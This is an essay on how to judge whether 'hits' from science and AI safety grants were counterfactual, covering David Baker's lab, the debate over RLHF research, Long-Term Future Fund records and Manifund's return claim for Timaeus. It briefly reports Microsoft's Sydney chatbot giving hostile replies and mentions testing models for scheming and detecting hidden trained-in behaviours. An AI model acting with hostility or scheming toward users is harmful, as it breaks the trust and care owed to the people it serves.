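Near-miss comparisons measure averages, while the value of a hits-based portfolio depends on rare exceptions. The comparisons also need large samples. If 1% of funded projects and 0.5% of near misses become hits, a researcher would need about 4,700 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Choosing among borderline proposals by lottery would make the groups more comparable, but a foundation that makes 230 grants still could not detect such a difference from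 its own records.

The comparisons also follow the applicants, so they cannot show whether somebody else produced the result. If a team that was denied a grant abandons its argument checker and a company releases one a month later, the grant will seem to have mattered enormously to the team, although it would hardly have mattered to users.

Another approach is to work backwards from the successes. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, describes a study he wrote with Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. They identified the worst-scoring 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller budget would have eliminated, and looked for links to drugs approved since 2000. The patents on 14 drugs directly acknowledged support from these grants, and more than half of the drugs had patents citing at least one paper that the grants had funded. This is good evidence that low-scoring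 grants contributed to valuable work. It doesn't show how many drugs depended on them, because another laboratory might have published the same finding or the inventors might have developed the drug without it.

### Rivals who arrived at the same time

Simultaneous discoveries are better evidence about whether someone else would have produced a result. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, according to *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024). Robert Merton later collected 264 cases and argued that discoveries are largely inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists.

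Merton's theory implied that the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found that a few discoveries had many more discoverers than this model predicts. The pattern held in four sets of cases, including Merton's own and 880 from the protein structure records that Hill and Stein used. An average rate of rediscovery may therefore mislead a funder who applies it to a particular hit, which could be one of the discoveries that many people made.

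Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Lists of multiple discoveries are weak support for this because they leave out everything that only one person discovered. For modern science, Li and colleagues searched for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper. They measured displacement with the disruption index, which is high when later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without being interchangeable. Even if breakthroughs are inevitable, Li and colleagues think funding shapes how and when they happen, which is enough for steering.

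Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that a single citation can distort the disruption index. If two papers make the same discovery and one cites the other, the index can fall from its highest possible value to its lowest. Their alternative measure uses the wider network of citations, and the ten landmark papers on which it disagreed most with the disruption index were all connected to simultaneous breakthroughs. But they also count a breakthrough as simultaneous when a single team spreads it over several papers, and such cases don't show whether anyone else would have made the breakthrough.

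Li and colleagues point out that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed a double helix for DNA in 1953, the same year as James Watson and Francis Crick. But the two proposals were not fully independent, because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. Their success is therefore poor evidence of what they would have done without her.

If a rival later produced an equally good version independently, a foundation can treat the gap between the two dates as the most time its project could have saved. The protein records are especially helpful because they show which teams were already working on a structure when someone else finished first. In most fields such teams change direction and leave no trace, so finding no rival to the argument checker would be little evidence that nobody else would have built it.

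### Testimony and hindsight

The people who did the work often know things that no data set contains, such as which other donors turned them down and what they would have done next. But they also have reasons to slant their answers. Grantees who hope for another grant have an incentive to say that the work would have been impossible without the first, and people accused of doing harm have one to say that the harm would have happened anyway.

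Specific questions are more useful than asking the argument checker's builders whether the grant was essential. The foundation could ask how many months of savings they had, which applications were still open and what jobs they had been offered. It could also ask rejected applicants and rivals, who have less reason to flatter it. A rival who abandoned a similar tool can say how far it had got.

Even honest witnesses are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. It can make the invention look inevitable, so that the funder gets too little credit, or make the funder's choice look wise, so that the funder gets too much. Suppose a reviewer would have put the chance of a replacement at 50% before the argument checker succeeded, but says 90% afterwards because the idea now seems obvious. The estimated counterfactual share then falls from 50%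 to 10%, although the reviewer has no new evidence about rivals.

A foundation can best judge whether a hit was counterfactual if it wrote down its estimates before the outcome was known. When it makes a grant, it can record who else might fund the project, who else is working on the problem and when it expects a rival to finish. If it does the same for the proposals it rejects, it can later check whether its guesses about other funders were accurate. For an old grant with no such record, it can look for what people wrote at the time.

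### David Baker's laboratory

Coefficient Giving has supported David Baker's protein-design laboratory since 2017 and includes it on its list of hits. It says the projects on this list had "limited early support from other funders", which would make its money hard to replace.

Baker had other money, including flexible funding as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. In 2019 the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organiser TED, gave his institute $45 million. Baker might have found this money even without the earlier grant, only two years later, or the earlier grant might have produced the progress that convinced the new donors.

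Other groups developed similar tools at about the same time. Coefficient Giving highlights two of the laboratory's tools: RFdiffusion, which generates the shapes of new proteins, and ProteinMPNN, which finds an amino acid sequence likely to fold into a given shape. Researchers at Meta published a tool for the second task in 2022, the same year as ProteinMPNN. In December 2022, the same month Baker's team first described RFdiffusion in a paper, the company Generate Biomedicines described Chroma, which generates proteins by a similar method. Judging by these descriptions, any lead was a few weeks at most.

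Scientists could download RFdiffusion from the spring of 2023, and Chroma only from that autumn. RFdiffusion's lead as a free tool was therefore more than half a year, and perhaps longer if competition from it was one reason the company behind Chroma released its code.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was both a rival to Baker's group and a source of ideas. RFdiffusion builds on RoseTTAFold, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Baker's group developed RoseTTAFold within months of DeepMind presenting its more accurate AlphaFold 2 in late 2020. Without DeepMind, RFdiffusion would probably have come later, but few laboratories could have responded so quickly. If the 2017 grant paid for the people who made that response possible, it may have mattered more than one would infer from the dates of the later tools.

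The Nobel Prize is a poor measure of what the grant changed. Coefficient Giving says that the new tools helped Baker win it, but his half of the prize was for computational protein design in general, and the Nobel committee highlighted a protein that his group had designed in 2003.

The grant may still have been a counterfactual hit. Suppose free protein-design tools are worth $1 billion a year (an invented figure). A seven-month lead would then be worth up to about $580 million. If there was an even chance that Baker would have found the same money elsewhere in time, the grant's expected value falls to at most $290 million. The true figure could be much lower, because few people use a tool in its first months. To find out, Coefficient Giving would need to know which staff and computers its money paid for, and what Baker would have cut without it.

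### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most detailed public argument about whether a piece of AI safety research was replaceable concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use its predictions to train the first model to produce outputs people prefer. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards more ambitious methods of making AI systems do what people intend. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

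OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Some people concerned about AI risk concluded that the research had done harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development. Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The dispute was about whether others would have developed RLHF anyway, and whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without it. Money was not the main issue, since Christiano was employed by OpenAI, whose donations included $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

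Christiano thought that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have done it. He believed John Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. His main critic in the comments replied that the only other company with its own RLHF programme was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The critic added that Schulman also cared about safety, so he might have been open to arguments against doing it, and asked to see RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's.

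DeepMind's work could not easily provide that evidence. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but by then Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, had moved there. As in the case of Watson and Crick, the most obvious rivals were not independent. Later adoption by other companies could not settle the question either, because OpenAI had already published its results.

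Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have made much the same impression if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. He thought it succeeded mainly because its interface was convenient and people hadn't noticed how much AI had improved. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 without full RLHF and another with it, and Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. The two models may also have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone. If so, its failure suggests that RLHF was commercially important.

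Some evidence predates ChatGPT and so isn't coloured by hindsight about its success. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note written soon after OpenAI published its InstructGPT models in early 2022, predicted that they would be "a big deal". RLHF had let a model with 1.3 billion parameters perform as well as one with 175 billion. This result makes it harder to argue that the method was unimportant, but it also gave every AI company a reason to develop it.

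The two sides were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. The critic first compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until the critic explained that total investment for 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase only 2–5%. Christiano then guessed that without ChatGPT's release, very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. Christiano put the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days, which he called a wild guess.

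Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good reply, because having a technique sooner can help some people more than others. In 2018 no company had a successful chatbot to sell, so having RLHF early may have done little for profits while giving safety researchers more time to study its failures.

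But Christiano also conceded that they had made less use of that time than he had hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but they needed about 100 times the scale he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact. Since this concession counts against his own research, it is probably more reliable than his guess about the few days.

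## What the records of AI safety funders show

The arguments over Baker's laboratory and RLHF each concern a single case, and both sides can usually find a plausible story about what would have happened otherwise. A funder's whole record might settle more, but when hits are rare, the record has to be long before anyone can learn much from it.

### How long a record has to be

With a hit rate of 1%, 100 independent grants have a 37% chance of producing no hits, and a funder needs to make about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one. As a rough rule, n failures in a row are strong evidence only against hit rates above 3/n, so 100 failures are strong evidence against a rate of 5%.

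A single success is weak evidence too. One hit in 100 grants is compatible with any true hit rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A funder should expand if its true rate is near the top of that range, but should probably stop if it is near the bottom.

The claim that hits will make up for the failures becomes unfalsifiable if the funder can revise it after each disappointment. Suppose a foundation expects 1% of its grants to become hits worth $1 billion each, and 300 grants produce none. It could say that hits are ten times rarer than it thought but ten times more valuable. The expected value stays the same, but the chance of 300 failures in a row rises from 5% to 74%, so the record no longer looks bad. The foundation could also say that its grants need another ten years to produce a hit.

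To make the claim testable, the foundation has to write down in advance how often it expects a hit, what would count as one, and by when. A long enough run of failures would then count against the claim. A handful of hits would also count against it if they were all replaceable or too small to make up for the failures, and the foundation could discover that without making hundreds of grants.

One AI safety funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, does have a long record. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. If each grant had a 1% chance of being a hit, the chance of no hits among 820 would be about 1 in 3,800, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation for having none. But it is hard to decide which grants, if any, were hits.

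### Twenty-three grants from 2018 and 2019

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere tried to find out what had become of grants from two of the fund's early rounds. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
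| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Very little information was available about another six, which received 36% of the money. If all six also did at least as well as expected, the true figure would be 74%.

Sempere searched Google and two discussion sites for each grantee, and mostly did not contact the people involved. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. When he followed up with some grantees who had little online presence, he found that several had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He also kept most individual verdicts private, partly to spare people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, so outsiders cannot check them.

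The two ratings Sempere published show that a grant can succeed and still be far from a hit. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant as more successful than expected, but added that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not measure. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, and its organiser said it survived because of the grant. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected.

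Both ratings compare a project with its own goals, so a modest project that went to plan scores better than an ambitious one that fell short. A commenter pointed out that the table is consistent with a single grant having produced 99% of the impact, and that Sempere could have rated that grant as disappointing. At a hit rate of 1%, a sample of 23 grants had only a 21% chance of containing at least one hit.

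### Whether a low success rate is a good sign

Sempere put the fund's success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A commenter thought the rate was high enough to suggest that the fund wasn't taking enough risk.

Sempere replied that failures should make a funder more optimistic only if the funder is choosing among safe projects of little value, worthless projects, and a few "golden tickets" that look like the worthless ones until they succeed. He doubted that real projects fall neatly into these groups. If the impact of an organisation's projects follows a power law, a funder should expect less from the next project after a run of failures and more after some successes.

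The commenter agreed about that case but worried about selection. A fund that prefers typical, safe-looking proposals may unknowingly reject the ones that would have achieved the most. Nearly all its grants would do reasonably well, but it could still achieve less than a fund that chose by lottery. The commenter thought it implausible that the Long-Term Future Fund was that bad.

They were partly answering different questions. Suppose a safe grant is certain to produce $100,000 of benefit, while a long shot has a 1% chance of producing $50 million, or $500,000 on average. A fund with a 1% success rate then does five times as much good per grant as one with a 100% success rate. If the long shot would produce only $5 million, the safe fund does twice as much good. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a donor can't tell from them which fund is better without estimating what the successes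 are worth.

### Gaps in the fund's later record

The fund grew quickly after the grants that Sempere reviewed, and it published less about each grant. It made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 of the grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to publish reports on their grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, had stopped requiring detailed reports because the fund could barely keep up with its applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) defended both changes, arguing that optional publicity gave the fund access to better grants. She may be right, but the changes also prevent outsiders from fully counting the fund's hits and failures.

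Bergal named seven public grantees who stood out as "great", including Miles and the training programme MATS. These were only examples, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. The fund was an early supporter of MATS but not its only one, since MATS grew out of a project that Coefficient Giving's predecessor had paid for.

Even a complete record may be a poor guide to the future. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund explained in *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund* that the new team would not inherit the name because the track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for them. It has promised quarterly reports, but if 1% of its grants are hits, seeing none would not be surprising until it had made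 about 300 grants.

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund, a charity that gives experts budgets to spend on projects they choose, has made a much bolder claim based on a single grant. In August 2023 four of these experts, called regrantors, gave $143,000 to a team that became Timaeus. The team wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Another funder gave Timaeus about $455,000 more that autumn. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the new alignment organisation that Coefficient Giving gave $160 million.

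Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) asks what the first donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. Credit Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
3. Divide $32 million by $599,700 to get a 53-fold return.
4. Multiply the first $143,000 by 53 to get $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

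The calculation treats each year's donations as a single funding round and assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the organisation every year. Under these assumptions, the organisation's value rises in proportion to the money it raises.

Real investors would have earned less, because a startup that raises money issues new shares, which shrink the stakes of earlier investors. If each year's donors had bought 20% of Timaeus, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the first donors' stake to about half its original size, and their return would have been 27-fold.

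Timaeus's 20% share is also a choice, which Manifund calls conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the rest from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A 50% share would give a 133-fold return, and a 5% share would give a 13-fold return. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. If only the certain $108 million is counted, a 20% share gives a 36-fold return. The first grant would then be worth about $5.2 million, roughly Manifund's whole regranting budget.

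A more basic problem is that Manifund's method counts the $160 million, which is a cost, as a return. Unlike a company's valuation, which at least reflects what investors expect to get back, the size of a grant reflects what a funder is willing to give up. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and Manifund's method would still give a 53-fold return if they all did.

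The grant shows that a well-informed funder thought highly of Resolution. But Coefficient Giving says that moving money is not its ultimate goal, and that the amount it spends is only a proxy for finding good opportunities. If Resolution had not existed, Coefficient Giving could have spent the $160 million on something else. If that next-best option would have done 90% as much good per dollar, having Resolution to fund added only 10% of the grant's value. Timaeus's share would then fall from $32 million to $3.2 million, and the return from 53-fold to about five-fold.

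Manifund's method makes more sense if good organisations are much scarcer than money. EA Funds believes they are, and expects the shortage to worsen as AI wealth flows into philanthropy. If so, the next-best option might be far worse than Resolution, and helping to found an organisation that can use $160 million well would be a considerable achievement.

### What the first grant changed

The grant's counterfactual impact depends on what Timaeus would have done without it. When Timaeus applied on Manifund in 2023, it had no other funding yet but had sent similar requests to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both approved them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $29,400 for Timaeus through Lightspeed and $426,000 through its own process, all of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Together these make up the $455,000 in Manifund's calculation.

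In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, written for prospective donors, Richardson (2025) reviewed Manifund's grants and thought that Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway, though this was not guaranteed. In a note in the review, a colleague recalled a "game of chicken" in which the regrantors all thought Timaeus was obviously good but each waited for somebody else to pay. Everybody thought the project was obviously good, so it was unlikely to go without money for long.

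Jesse Hoogland, who led the team, said that the grant let it start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". He was also fairly sure that having a public grant helped Timaeus raise money later. The dates fit the first claim. The team had been planning since June 2023, and when *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) launched the organisation in October, Manifund was already paying for its research.

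Suppose the lead was four months. Its value depends on how long it lasted. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a later application, the team says it had raised $800,000, enough to last until January 2025, which works out at roughly $50,000 a month. If a dollar of research is worth a dollar, and Resolution spends Timaeus's $32 million over two years, the possibilities look like this:

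| What the first grant changed | Value of the gain | Per dollar granted |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus did four more months of work at its early size | $0.2 million | $1.40 |
| There was a 5% chance that Timaeus would otherwise never have started | $1.6 million | $11 |
| Timaeus's part of Resolution also began four months sooner | $5.3 million | $37 |

The last row is the least likely. Resolution's founders say they are starting now because AI systems have recently become good enough at coding and mathematics to automate some of their research, and because funding has grown. Neither change depended on whether Timaeus began in August or December 2023, so if it had started in December, it could probably still have joined the same merger. The 5% in the middle row is invented, but it shows that a small chance of the founders giving up could matter more than the delay.

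Manifund argues that a few months can be very valuable because in one forecast the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. But a safety project that got a three-month head start in 2023 will help then only if it is still ahead.

The research is better evidence than the fundraising. Within a year the team reported that sudden changes during training, called phase transitions, occur in small models and that its tools could detect them. In larger models it found stages of development but not the same sharp transitions. The first grant was meant to find out whether the agenda was worth pursuing, and Richardson concluded that it was.

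Later work was less distinctive. Timaeus sought $670,000 for four further projects, and donors on Manifund gave $80,680. In August 2026 Hoogland reported that one project had led to two papers and continuing research, and that the team had never done a second. The team left the third, a way of testing models by understanding them, partly unpublished because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas. Someone else independently completed a project much like the fourth, a method for detecting hidden behaviours trained into a model.

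The first application included this claim about developmental interpretability: "This agenda and its impact would not exist without us." That may be true of the agenda as a whole, but by the grantee's account, two of these four projects were at least partly replaceable. Adam Gleave, one of the second grant's donors, gave Timaeus some credit for popularising this kind of research, citing a team at another organisation that had begun its own version. Such imitation would count in the grant's favour.

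A reader of Manifund's post suggested that when a large funder supports a project that a small funder has already backed, it should repay the small funder's grant. Small funders would then have a reason to look for projects that Coefficient Giving was likely to support, instead of avoiding them. This would get good projects started sooner, but it would also draw early money towards projects that were about to be funded anyway.

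### The other successes and disappointments

Manifund cited the Timaeus grant again when it raised money for its 2026 programme, arguing that a hits-based programme can show its worth with only a handful of successes (Manifund, 2026). This reasoning holds if the successes are worth more than the whole budget and the other grants do no harm on balance. Kremer's team reasoned the same way about Development Innovation Ventures, but they multiplied the number of people each innovation reached by an estimated benefit, while Manifund's headline figure is a comparison of two sums of money.

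The grants on Manifund's list add up to about $740,000, or a seventh of what its regrantors had given away. Some of them look harder to replace than Timaeus:

- Robert Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, received $7,200 for five weeks of research that he would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.
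- ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, received $38,000 when it was running on $35,000 a year. One regrantor thought other philanthropists were scared of the subject. It now has five full-time staff.
- Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, and Joseph Bloom received $25,000 for six months of independent research. They later worked together on widely used tools for studying the insides of AI models.
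- A team that included a PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000 to write a test of hazardous knowledge, which became a standard benchmark for research on making models forget such knowledge.
- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, received $335,000. Manifund finds this one less exciting, because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

Long called his grant "absolutely clutch", and plausibly nobody else was about to offer him five weeks' pay. It is less clear whether those five weeks decided what he did a year later. Manifund chose the list with the help of an AI model that ranked its past grants. The model may have been less biased than the staff, but it could hardly determine what would have happened without each grant.

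Richardson's review also names three grants that suited the programme less well. Epoch AI received $200,000 for a confidential benchmark, although it already had large funders. Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies build more powerful models. Dan Hendrycks, a regrantor, gave $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation. He objected to the grant being on the list because the publication had launched only a couple of weeks earlier. SaferAI, which studies how companies manage AI risks, received $100,000 when Richardson feared it was growing too fast.

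These three grants cost almost four times as much as the first grant to Timaeus. Manifund objected mostly that the money went to organisations that other people already supported, and it stressed that the grants might have been good ones, so they are not examples of grants that came to nothing. A donor would have to work through Manifund's public list of regrants to find out how many did.

Coefficient Giving admits to clearer disappointments. Its funding for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a mosquito population, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives from malaria. After COVID-19 it supported campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed spending. Many of its science projects finished without materially advancing their field, and others stalled. Coefficient Giving gives no amounts or failure rates, so readers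 can't compare these losses with its hits.

The three successes it describes at length are also from outside AI safety: Baker's laboratory, the housing campaign and a farm animal campaign that won commitments from over 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. They are some evidence that Coefficient Giving can find hits, but in fields where success is easier to recognize than in AI safety.

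### Survivorship bias and self-assessment

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted or succeeded, because the others have dropped out of sight. Suppose 50 small funders make 20 grants each, and every grant has a 1% chance of becoming a hit. About nine of the funders will have at least one hit. If those nine publish their records and the other 41 close, a donor will see nine funders with hit rates of 5% or more, at least five times the true rate, even if every record is accurate.

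A second bias arises because funders mostly evaluate their own grants, often while asking for money. Manifund's list of successes appeared in an appeal to donors. The people who know most about a grant also tend to have ties to the grantee. Evan Hubinger, the main donor behind the first Timaeus grant, had been Hoogland's mentor and was an adviser to Timaeus when it launched. Gleave disclosed that he, too, was an informal adviser when he supported its second application. Such ties can help a funder recognise talent early, but they make it a poor judge of its own choices.

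Sempere was surprised that neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor a large donor had already done a review like his. In the discussion that followed, the head of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that enough readers approved of, whatever its conclusions. He thought it would be hard to pay for thorough work without encouraging reviewers to say what the fund wanted to hear.

### The study that lacked data

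Peter Hurford had proposed a more ambitious test soon after Karnofsky's essay, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* He worried that hits-based giving with poor selection might amount to giving at random, and that the famous successes might reflect survivorship bias. He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975–2000 and dividing the total value of their greatest hits by everything they had spent. If the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people, he would be fairly convinced. He offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the question to his satisfaction.

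By March 2017 he had a volunteer, a collaborator and a more detailed plan:

1. List the 20 largest funders of foreign aid from 1975 to 2000, and score each from 1 (relies on proven programmes) to 5 (hits-based).
2. Take the five largest funders of each kind.
3. From each funder's ten largest grants, choose two that probably had the highest impact and two that were probably average, which makes 40 grants in all.
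4. Hide the funders' names, have two people rank the grants, and estimate the impact of each as well as possible.

Hurford and his collaborator expected this to take 70 hours and raised the payment to $2,000. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the original study of the ten biggest foundations was not feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records and those that did usually started after 2000.

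The revised plan had two weaknesses. It covered only each funder's largest grants, but a hit may begin with a small grant, as some of Manifund's seem to have done. Choosing the grants that probably did best also makes the sample more likely to include a hit, but leaves out many of the failures that the hits have to make up for. Hurford's first idea, dividing the value of the hits by all the money spent, avoids the second problem.

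Outside evaluation of current funders has also been slow. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assesses funds before recommending them. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it approached eight candidates working on catastrophic risks in 2026, and only one, which funds nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it will have been making grants for less than a year. An evaluator will be able to examine how the fund chooses projects, but will be much too early to count its hits.
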